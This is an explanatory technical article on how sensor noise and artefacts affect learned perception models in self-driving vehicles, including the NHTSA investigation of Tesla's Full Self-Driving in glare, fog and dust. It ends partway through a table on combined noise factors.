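# Sensor Noise and Artefacts in the Machine-Learning Perception of Self-Driving Vehicles

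## What sensors measure, how they err, and what is already well engineered

In a self-driving vehicle, a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The engineering society SAE grades such systems from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver has to supervise constantly; from Level 3, the driver may do something else while the system drives. The computer senses the road mainly with cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and radar. Perception is the step that turns the sensor data into a description of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Much of it now relies on learned models, which are programs, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fit to example data instead of writing it by hand.

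Sensor data always contain errors. Night images are grainy, low sun streaks images with flare, and lidar in a snowstorm records snowflakes as points. Engineers have good methods for measuring such errors in the sensors. They know far less about whether a learned model still gives the right answer despite the errors, and how much it was using the sensor at all.

### From the road to the driving decision

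*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a driving system into sensors, data processing, planning and vehicle control. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb at dusk, light from the pedestrian's coat falls on the camera chip. An image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns raw camera readings into a finished image, fills in the colours, smooths the grain and adjusts the brightness. A learned model converts the image into a list of objects, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead, confidence 93%". The planner, which already has a route, uses the list to choose a manoeuvre, here giving way, and computes a path and speed that the car can physically follow. The control system then applies the brakes. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, skip the list. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous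 Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026), for instance, one model takes in camera frames and outputs the vehicle's future positions.

A planner that works from a list of detected objects cannot check it against a second source. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the planner has to treat the list as the truth, so even a faultless planner can drive dangerously. The list may omit an object that is present, such as a pedestrian (a false negative), or include one that does not exist (a false positive). False positives are dangerous too, because emergency braking for a nonexistent object exposes the car to a collision from behind.

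Suppose ten pedestrians are in view and a detector reports eight, of which six are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, is 6/10, or 60%. The detector attaches a confidence to every report, and an engineer can choose the minimum confidence to accept. Raising this minimum usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all minimum confidences, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes of object. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is the standard score for object detection. Because it is an average, it does not distinguish a missed child at 10 metres from a missed van at 80 metres.

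### Camera, lidar and radar

Cameras are passive sensors that record existing light, while lidar and radar are active sensors that emit energy and measure what comes back.

A camera has a grid of pixels behind its lens. During the exposure, each pixel converts a fraction of the photons that reach it into electrons. The electronics turn this charge into a voltage, amplify it and digitise it. The resulting number measures the brightness in one direction but not the distance, so the system has to infer distance with a learned model or compute it by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side.

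A typical lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. The light covers the distance *d* twice, so *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between pulse and echo. The echo from a car 50 metres away arrives after about 334 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points from one sweep.

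Automotive radar usually transmits "chirps", radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo arrives, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Small shifts in the echo from one chirp to the next give the speed, and a row of antennas gives the direction. The fast Fourier transform turns the echoes into a map of signal strength by distance and speed. Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection then compares each cell of the map with its neighbours and reports a target only where the echo is far enough above the local noise.

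### Noise, artefacts and two calculations

Sensor noise is random variation that would differ if the sensor recorded the same scene again. An artefact is a structured feature of the data that comes from the sensor, its processing or its surroundings rather than from an object in the scene. The European Machine Vision Association's camera-testing standard (EMVA, 2021) uses two images taken at the same exposure to separate noise from one kind of artefact, fixed differences between pixels. Subtracting one image from the other cancels these differences, and half the variance of the result gives the variance of the noise. EMVA objects to the common name for the fixed differences, "fixed pattern noise", because they do not vary in time.

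In a camera, the irregular arrival of photons is noise, while lens flare, which is light scattered inside the lens onto other parts of the image, is an artefact. In a lidar, slight variations in timing from pulse to pulse are noise. If a pulse reflects off a shop window before it hits a car, the lidar records a false return behind the glass, which is an artefact. In a radar, heat in the receiver causes noise in the measured echo strength, and a wave that reflects off a guard rail before it hits a lorry can produce an artefact in the form of a second, false lorry beyond the rail. Snow is a borderline case. Pandharipande and colleagues show lidar frames full of dense false points from snowflakes. Each point is about as random as noise, but the points count as artefacts because the surroundings cause them.

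Photon noise is a matter of physics and equal for all cameras. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average (strictly *N* electrons, since it converts only part of the light), the count scatters with a standard deviation of √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore *N*/√*N* = √*N*. A bright pixel with 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, and a dark one with 100 photons has a ratio of 10. The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. Variances add up, so with a read noise of *r* electrons

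SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²).

For *r* = 5, the signal-to-noise ratio of the pixel with 100 photons drops from 10 to 100/√125, or about 8.9. The bright pixel's ratio falls only from 100 to 99.9. At 10 photons, read noise nearly halves the ratio, from 3.2 to 1.7, which is one reason cameras perform much worse in darkness than at dusk.

This formula applies to raw data. EMVA excludes images from its linear noise model if processing has filled in the colours, removed noise or sharpened the edges, because noise is then no longer independent between neighbouring pixels. Most learned models work on images that have gone through these steps.

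A lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and because the pulse covers the distance twice, a timing error of 1 nanosecond shifts a point by about 15 centimetres. Random errors of that size scatter the points on a flat tailgate by roughly 15 centimetres, while a constant error leaves the tailgate flat but places it about 15 centimetres too near or too far.

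### What engineers can settle on the sensor alone

The choice of sensor type, range, resolution and placement is the mature part of the field. An engineer can specify each of these, calculate what it implies, and check the result without a learned model. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (Gamage and Donzella, 2025) uses a simulated radar with an angular resolution of 1.6 degrees, which corresponds to 2.8 metres at a distance of 100 metres, somewhat less than the width of a motorway lane. Its simulated stereo camera has lenses *b* = 0.12 metres apart, a focal length *f* of 2,400 pixels and a matching error *e* of half a pixel. The camera's error at distance *d* is roughly *d*²*e*/(*fb*), which is 17 centimetres at 10 metres but 4.3 metres at 50 metres. An engineer can decide from these figures alone to use radar or lidar for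 the longer distances.

Shared test methods are newer than the sensors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found no standard metrics for automotive sensors and named weather as the largest gap in test facilities. It called for access to manufacturers' raw sensor data so that testers could assess the hardware separately from the algorithms. The IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* working group likewise reported that the industry had no consistent way to measure automotive image quality. Its standard, published in March 2025, covers noise, flare, flicker, dynamic range and geometry, among other subjects (IEEE, 2025).

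For lidar, the engineering company fka (2022) presented a German specification, DIN SAE SPEC 91471, for assessing range, accuracy, precision and robustness from the point cloud, whatever the sensor's design. A companion document, DIN's *Test methods for LiDAR Performance in adverse conditions* (2026), is dated April 2026. ISO's international lidar standard, which also covers interference and ghost points, was still a draft in June 2026. Sensor testing is therefore mature, though parts of it are new. A laboratory can now measure how noisy a camera or lidar is, but these documents do not cover testing the learned model that processes the sensor's data.

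### Where the configuration reaches the learned model

Vehicle makers often choose the sensors first. According to Gamage and Donzella, they base the choice on engineering experience, suppliers' specifications or what other vehicles carry, then simulate coverage and packaging without linking them to how well the perception functions perform. Li, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, write that lidar layouts often rely on "industry experience and design aesthetics". This approach can do harm because, as several studies have found, range, resolution and placement are not matters of the sensor alone.

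An early simulation study, *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), found that lidar placement changed average precision by up to 10%. The losses can be much larger when a model trained on one sensor layout is used on another. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) replayed identical scenes in the driving simulator CARLA under 14 camera arrangements, or rigs, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. They trained four camera-based detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. When the field of view differed from anything in the training data, three of the four failed almost completely. One detector trained on a mixture of six rigs still scored between 38% and 71% lower on three unseen rigs than a detector trained on the rig being tested.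 These were compact detectors with an average mAP of only 9 to 16 on the rigs they were trained on, so the size of the losses may not carry over to a production system.

The effect is milder in real recordings. For *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) collected lidar data in Japan with a robotaxi, which has one main lidar on the roof, and a bus, which has lidars at the front, rear and corners. On the bus recordings, a detector trained on taxi data reached an mAP of 53.1, against 62.0 for one trained on bus data. The loss was fairly small for cars and pedestrians but varied widely between classes, and the score for detecting buses was 36.4. Further training on a tenth of the labelled data from the bus raised the overall score to 61.8 and the score for detecting buses to 70.9. Labels generated by another model gave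 no such gain (52.0).

Both studies undermine only part of the maturity claim. In the Japanese case, a modest amount of labelled data recovered most of the lost performance. Bader and colleagues devised a measure of the distance between two rigs from the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. After calibration on a few controlled rigs, it ranked the losses on other rigs well for three detectors (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) but hardly at all for the fourth (0.10). Geometry therefore affects the learned model, but engineers can often anticipate the effect. The measure leaves out lens distortion, photometric differences and hardware artefacts.

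Better sensor specifications do not guarantee better results either. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark of roadside lidars, units with 80 and 128 laser beams detected objects about equally well. An "effective beam count", calculated for each object type and distance, explained part of how accurately the detectors placed their boxes, but had no significant relation to how many objects they found. Gamage and Donzella fed simulated radar data to a model that predicts where surrounding cars will go. They tested six fields of view from 30 to 180 degrees, and the narrowest gave the predictions closest to those from perfect data in all six lane-change scenes. They suspect that a wide view brought in irrelevant traffic. With the camera, however, 30 degrees was the worst setting. Six scenes and one model are weak evidence for a design rule, but they are enough to show that a wider view can make predictions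 worse.

The study by Li and colleagues is the most directly relevant to noise because it varied both lidar placement and data quality. They mounted four low-resolution lidars in several layouts in the CARLA simulator, trained detectors on clean data from each layout, and tested them on clean data and on six simulated corruptions. The corruptions included snow and crosstalk, which is the contamination of a lidar's readings by signals from other sources. The scores below are for cars only, in a layout called Center and a more spread-out one called Pyramid.

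| Detector | Layout | Clean | Snow | Crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Center | 46.5 | 37.4 | 25.7 |
| PointPillars | Pyramid | 46.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| CenterPoint | Center | 55.8 | 18.9 | 31.6 |
| CenterPoint | Pyramid | 55.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| BEVFusion-L | Center | 52.5 | 27.0 | 8.3 |
| BEVFusion-L | Pyramid | 51.0 | 15.0 | 23.7 |

On clean data, the layout changes a detector's score by at most 1.5 points. On corrupted data, BEVFusion-L scores 12 points higher in the Center layout in snow and 15 points lower under crosstalk, while PointPillars' scores barely change between layouts. PointPillars scores lowest of the three on clean data but by far the highest in snow. The corruptions are simulated, and the detectors may rank differently in real snow. Measuring the lidar alone could not have revealed the differences between detectors in this table, because within each layout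 all three received the same point clouds.

### Why noise in a learned model is a different problem

Older perception software models noise explicitly. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking objects, combines each new measurement with its own prediction, weighting them according to their variances. Suppose the filter predicts a car at 50.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres, and the sensor reports 50.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. The measurement gets a weight of 0.30²/(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.8, and the estimate becomes 50.48 metres. If rain doubles the sensor's noise, the engineer changes 0.15 to 0.30, which lowers the weight to 0.5 and the estimate to 50.3 metres. Because the noise model is a number that anyone can read, a reviewer can see where it is wrong and correct it.

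A neural network has no explicit entry for sensor noise. The lidar detector of Tanaka and colleagues has about five million parameters, which training adjusts so that the output matches the labels on example recordings. How the network handles grain, flare or ghost returns depends on how often, and in what form, they occurred in those recordings. Molloy and McDermid see this as a difficulty for classical safety engineering, because developers never explicitly specify the function that the model learns. The model's confidence values are of limited help, because a "93%" beside a detected pedestrian is often not a statistically sound probability, and models tend to be overconfident on inputs that were rare in training.

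*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the same boundary for certification. It leaves sensors without machine learning to "traditional engineering approaches", but for sensors that use it, it asks for evidence about the algorithm, evidence about the extent and quality of the training data, and results from both simulated and real trials. Even the EMVA standard, which can express a camera's noise in single electrons, states that the effect of deviant pixels on the final application is hard to predict in general. The effect of noise on a model therefore has to be found by experiment, by running the model on noisy data and examining its output.

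A perception model can respond to sensor noise in three ways. If a car approaches a stationary lorry in heavy rain, the model tolerates the noise if it still reports the lorry correctly. It is misled if it misses the lorry, puts it in the wrong lane, mistakes it for a bridge or reports a second one that isn't there. It disregards the sensor if it gives much the same output whatever the sensor shows. For example, it may have learned to hold its lane and speed because that was right in most of the training examples. Noise in the images then changes nothing, so the model looks robust on an ordinary test and the problem is easy to overlook. A fusion model, which combines data from several sensor types, can disregard one of them in the same way. Camera noise appears harmless as long as the model can rely on the lidar, and the weakness shows when the lidar fails.

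The system also needs degradation detection, which recognises when sensor data have become poor and then warns the driver or changes the driving, for example by slowing down. This is separate from the model's ability to tolerate poor data. A model can tolerate haze without raising any alarm, and a model misled by haze may be in a car that has already handed control back to its driver. The danger arises when the model is misled and the driver gets no warning, which is the concern behind the US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. Good hardware only partly prevents this. Molloy and McDermid describe camera technology as extremely mature, with total failures now rather rare, but intermittent faults are less well controlled, and software has difficulty identifying faults on the analogue side of the sensor while the vehicle is running.

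## Glare, fog and dust: the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates Tesla's cars on highways and city streets, using only cameras to sense the road. In a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, which means that, despite the name, the driver must supervise it constantly. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs when sun glare, fog or airborne dust spoils the camera images.

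### The crash at Rimrock

The investigation began with crashes that Tesla had reported, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 160 kilometres north of Phoenix. According to a police statement in an Associated Press story carried by KQED, a collision between two vehicles blocked the left lane just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. Two people travelling in a Toyota 4Runner pulled over to direct traffic around the wreck. A Tesla Model Y struck their car and one of them, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because it was past midnight in Coordinated Universal Time.

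The sun was low, and Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* attributes the earlier collision to blinding glare as well. Police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and brought no charge, according to a news report quoted in azbikelaw's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Carscoops reports that direct sunlight obscures the road ahead in the car's own video, and Futurism adds that the car veers left after a man waves at it. The swerve alone does not show whether the software or the driver turned the wheel.

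The police report does not mention FSD. NHTSA learned of FSD's role from Tesla, which must report such crashes under a standing order that covers all carmakers. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to FSD's degradation detection the next day. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on how the system performed.

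### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of glare, fog or dust. One was the crash at Rimrock, and another caused a reported injury.

NHTSA's first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defined reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". General rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because the car has wipers and headlights, and some glare may too because a camera can shorten its exposure. The definition roughly covers the conditions in which the car has no simple way to restore a good image.

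Little of Tesla's answer is public. In December 2024 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently, arguing that they explained FSD's capability in reduced visibility and would help competitors. All of Tesla's reply to a July 2025 follow-up email is confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's evidence mainly through NHTSA's short summaries.

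On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Fox 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026), but the analysis can also end without one. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including models up to 2026. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury. Seven came from reports under the standing order or from the media, and two from Tesla. NHTSA listed no consumer complaints. It planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

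The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary with which NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, concludes that this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. In 2024, a crash also counted as relevant if FSD had been engaged within the preceding 30 seconds, but by July 2026 the limit was 15 seconds.

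The nine crashes can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether unassisted drivers would have done better on the same roads at the same hour. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how many miles FSD had driven in glare, fog and dust. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility.

### A lost vehicle and a late warning

The investigation concerns two failures, the first of which is in perception. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency does not say how many of these crashes there were, and it is unclear whether this description applies to all nine.

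The second failure is in degradation detection. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. An early warning can prevent a crash by letting an attentive driver brake, and FSD can also prevent one by braking for a vehicle it has tracked. Both safeguards failed in the additional crashes.

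NHTSA has narrowed its formal allegation to the second failure. In November 2024, it alleged a failure "to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". In 2026, it alleges that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla might therefore be able to satisfy the regulator by warning drivers earlier, even if FSD became no better at finding vehicles in glare.

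An alert "immediately before the crash" can come too late for the driver to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 7), or about 64 metres. To stop before hitting a stationary car, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 109 metres away, which is 3.6 seconds at full speed. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver can begin to brake. A driver who has been looking elsewhere needs an even earlier alert.

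Tesla concluded that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the degradation detection system.

### The warning system as a classifier

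NHTSA's later questions suggest that Tesla's degradation detection is itself a learned model, or contains one. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, the agency asks about two updates called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requests the size of their training, validation and test sets, the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. It also asks for the threshold at which each one triggers, and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

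The threshold matters because clear views are far more common than degraded ones. Tesla's real figures are not public, but as a hypothetical example, suppose the view is degraded in 50 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the failsafe triggers in 90% of the degraded minutes and 2% of the clear ones. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be false and drivers would soon ignore it. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, as with an object detector's minimum confidence. Here it usually delays warnings too.

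NHTSA appears to suspect a trade-off of this kind. It asks for every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections, and the false braking they cause, in reduced visibility, and whether each change affected the rate of missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Removing the chime makes frequent false alerts less annoying, but it also makes correct alerts easier to overlook. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as results from tests with drivers, and NHTSA has asked for any such studies.

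### What the regulator still had to ask

The July 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests. Several are for basic performance figures, which NHTSA evidently still lacked, at least in a usable form, more than 20 months after opening the case.

NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies an object in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. The two distances can differ because a system may detect an object before it can classify it as a lorry or a bridge. NHTSA also asks how accurately FSD measures relative speed in each condition. For conditions that vary in severity, it asks for parameters such as fog density.

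These distances limit the safe speed. If the software brakes half a second after detecting a stationary car, again at 7 metres per second squared, the Tesla needs about 79 metres to stop from 108 km/h. If glare cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 92 km/h. An engineer could use a table of detection distances to work out how much FSD should slow down in each condition. Regulators and drivers also need such a table to tell whether the car's speed in a given haze is reasonable.

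NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscuration after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged or hand over. It requests the time from first detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These separate times can help show whether a delay lies in recognising the obscuration or in alerting the driver. In the braking example above, the driver needed 3.6 seconds. If a bank of dust comes into view five seconds before the vehicle would reach a stopped car, recognition and alert together can take no more than 1.4 seconds.

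NHTSA then asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list those its engineers have found in tests or crashes, but they may miss others because the model gives no warning when it fails to recognise a condition. A complete answer would require comparing FSD's record of visibility with a separate one from a weather station or a human reviewer. A later section describes methods for such tests.

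The most discussed request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document. Electrek (2026) reads the request as directed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. That is a fair reading, but the document is not public. From the title alone, it could be a list of crashes that radar would have prevented, a proposal that Tesla rejected for good reasons, or something else.

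The letter also lists 15 of Tesla's public statements, including its post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement matches the system's designed and demonstrated capabilities, and whether it implies more automation than the system has. The statements are relevant to the late warnings because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road through glare.

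Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and Tesla's new method of processing camera data. The August deadline still applied to the questions on distances and warning times. The memo appears to be the latest substantive public step. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public version of Tesla's answers, a recall or a closure of the case. Tesla may well have answered confidentially, as it did before.

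### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and called the camera-only system Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. Tesla therefore knew that cameras could be degraded. The dispute is about how well this safeguard works and whether cameras alone are enough.

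Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyesight alone, so cars should be able to drive with cameras alone. At Rimrock, the glare also contributed to a collision before the Tesla arrived and was in the eyes of the Tesla's driver, so it is a hazard for people as well as machines. But if human eyesight fails in low sun, a system that matches it will fail there too. A careful driver who cannot see slows down, and a camera-only system can do the same only if it detects that its view is poor.

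A second argument for Tesla's choice is that extra sensors add confusion when they disagree. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera images show an empty road, the software has to choose which to rely on. A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and report a false one in 1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent. The car can brake when either sensor reports an obstacle or only when both do.

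| Braking rule | Obstacles missed, clear view | Obstacles missed, camera in glare | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Either sensor | 0.25% | 2.5% | about 2% |
| Both sensors | 9.75% | 52.5% | 0.01% |

In a clear view, the "either" rule doubles the camera's false alarms and the "both" rule nearly doubles its misses, so neither combination is better than the camera alone in every respect. This supports Tesla's argument, especially if false alarms cause sudden braking, which a later section covers. But if glare raises the camera's miss rate to an assumed 50%, the "either" rule misses only one obstacle in forty. The case for a second sensor is therefore strongest in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating, provided that the second sensor does not fail in them too. A fusion model can in principle learn when to rely on each sensor, but it may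 also learn to ignore one of them.

No public test settles how this works out in Tesla's cars. NHTSA has asked for any validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions. Comparing the same car with and without radar, in glare and in clear air, would provide the best evidence for either side. For now there are only indirect reports. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's coverage, repeats earlier claims that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. Musk is also said to have written privately that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. This account is third-hand and therefore weak evidence, but if it is accurate, he objected to the radars of the time rather than to a second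 sensor as such.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described "direct photon counting" as a breakthrough that stops glare from degrading its cameras' performance. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the method, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that have it. It also wants Tesla's assessment of whether the method would have improved detection in each crash. None of this information is public, so the only support for the claim is Tesla's own statement.

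The name suggests that the model works on something close to the raw pixel readings instead of an image finished for human viewing. If so, the method could help in some glare but not all. Suppose a dark car yields 100 electrons per pixel and the road behind it yields 200. Without glare, photon noise is between 10 and 14 electrons, so the difference of 100 is obvious. If scattered sunlight adds 5,000 electrons to every pixel, the noise rises to about 72 electrons, and the difference is only 1.4 times the noise in a single pixel. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 7 electrons, which makes the car easy to detect again. An image processor that compresses the bright tones for display may erase the difference, while a model that receives the raw readings could still use it.

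If the sunlight adds 20,000 electrons and each pixel can hold only 10,000, the pixels for both the car and the road read 10,000, and no processing of that frame can restore the difference between them. A shorter exposure might avoid this, but it also collects fewer photons from the car. Fog and dust also remove light coming from the object before it reaches the lens. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong word for a method that can use only what the pixels have recorded. Tesla's statement, as NHTSA reports it, concerned glare and not fog or dust.

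On an earnings call in April 2026, Tesla executives said that the company had also changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues, and that it was still working with NHTSA. This suggests that Tesla traced at least part of the problem to the cameras themselves, though it does not show how large a part.

### What a crash report cannot separate

NHTSA's finding that FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle has several possible explanations. The pixels may have been saturated, leaving no trace of the vehicle in the data. The remedy would then be a better camera or a second sensor. The raw readings may have contained a trace that was lost in image processing, in which case the processing would need to change. Or the trace may have reached the learned model, which failed to use it because low sun was rare in its training data or because it had learned to rely on something else,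 such as the usual flow of traffic. The model would then need different training.

"Lost track" is slightly more informative than "never detected" because it means that FSD detected the vehicle and then stopped reporting it. The model could therefore recognise that vehicle in at least some frames. A change in the data, in the model's handling of it, or in both may still explain the loss.

The public crash reports contain too little detail to show which of these explanations is right. In the report on another Tesla crash, Electrek found that the company had blacked out the description of what happened, the software version and the entry on whether the system was meant to operate on that road. Even an unredacted report would give the time, place, speed and outcome, which don't show whether the camera or the model was at fault.

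The crash files that NHTSA requested in July include video with and without the system's annotations, logs from the car's internal network, and the path that FSD had planned. If a reviewer can make out the stopped vehicle in a frame where the annotations show none, the information was in the image and the model did not use it. But a vehicle that no reviewer can find in the video may still be present in the raw readings, as in the example of the dark car, because processing and compression may have removed it from the recorded video. To settle such a case, an engineer would need to examine the raw data from the crash, or recreate the glare and run the same model on it.

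## Thirty camera noise factors, alone and in combination

In a laboratory, engineers can isolate the effect of a disturbance such as glare by running a learned model on a clean recording, then running it again on the same recording with only that disturbance added. Any change in the output comes from the disturbance. A real crash doesn't allow this comparison, because the disturbance occurs once, along with everything else that happened on the road. A research group that formed at the University of Warwick has used this method since 2020, starting from a list of what can disturb a sensor.

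### From the cause to the disturbed data

The list comes from the parameter diagram, or P-diagram, a reliability engineering tool that sorts the influences pushing a system away from its ideal behaviour. Engineers call these influences "noise factors", a broader term than sensor noise because it also covers the causes of artefacts. The diagram has five groups: differences between individual units, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems.

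*A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020) first applied the diagram to lidar. It identified 16 factors and noted which of four quantities each disturbs: the strength of the echo, its time of flight, the direction of the beam or the position of the resulting point. An unstable clock disturbs only the time of flight, while vehicle vibration disturbs the beam direction. A damaged lens weakens the echo and can bend the beam, which puts the point in the wrong place. Engineers who know which quantity a factor disturbs can alter that quantity in recorded or simulated data.

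*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan, Baris and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to cameras and identified 30 noise factors. These factors disturb pixel brightness, pixel position, the frame rate and the number of dropped frames. The examples below come from an adapted list of 22 factors in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025).

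| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Differences between units | misaligned sensor and lens, impurities in the lens, variable image processing |
| Change over time | ageing electronics, a mounting that vibrates, pollutants entering the camera |
| Usage | scratches, dirt on the lens, a camera knocked out of position |
| Environment | saturated pixels, low light, extreme temperature |
| Interaction with other systems | windscreen distortion, unstable power supply, electromagnetic interference |

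Most of these factors cause artefacts, and only a few, such as low light, mainly increase random noise. The list omits rare cases such as reflections that produce ghost objects.

Several factors are usually present at once. Shahbeigi and colleagues gave each of their 22 factors two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and removed contradictory combinations. This left 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations within the five groups. Taking one combination from each group gives 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million situations, far too many to test. If the damage from separate factors added up, engineers could test each factor alone and calculate the rest.

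### Why separate losses do not add up

The first sign that noise factors can do more damage together than alone came from lidar. Chan and colleagues took one 32-beam lidar scan of a road junction, blocked five of the beams and simulated rain of 7 millimetres per hour. The blocked beams removed some points, and the rain shifted and weakened others. A conventional clustering algorithm then grouped the points into objects. With either disturbance alone, the surrounding vehicles still formed clusters, though often badly distorted ones. With both, the vehicle in front no longer formed a cluster, and only two of the three on the left did. This is weak evidence because the researchers used a single scan, chose the settings to maximise the effect and judged the clusters by eye. They also didn't test a learned model.

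Li, Chan and colleagues ran neural networks for object detection on disturbed camera images. They simulated dirt or other obstructions on the lens and distortion by the windscreen, two factors that they regarded as always present and independent of each other. They applied each factor alone and then both together, and the combined performance loss was not simply the sum of the two separate losses.

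Adding the separate effects of two noise factors can overestimate or underestimate their combined effect. Suppose a detector finds all 100 cars in clean images, misses 20 when the lens is dirty and misses 10 when the windscreen distorts the image. The sum is 30 missed cars, but the detector could miss fewer or more when both factors are present.

| How the two factors interact | Cars missed with both |
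|---|---|
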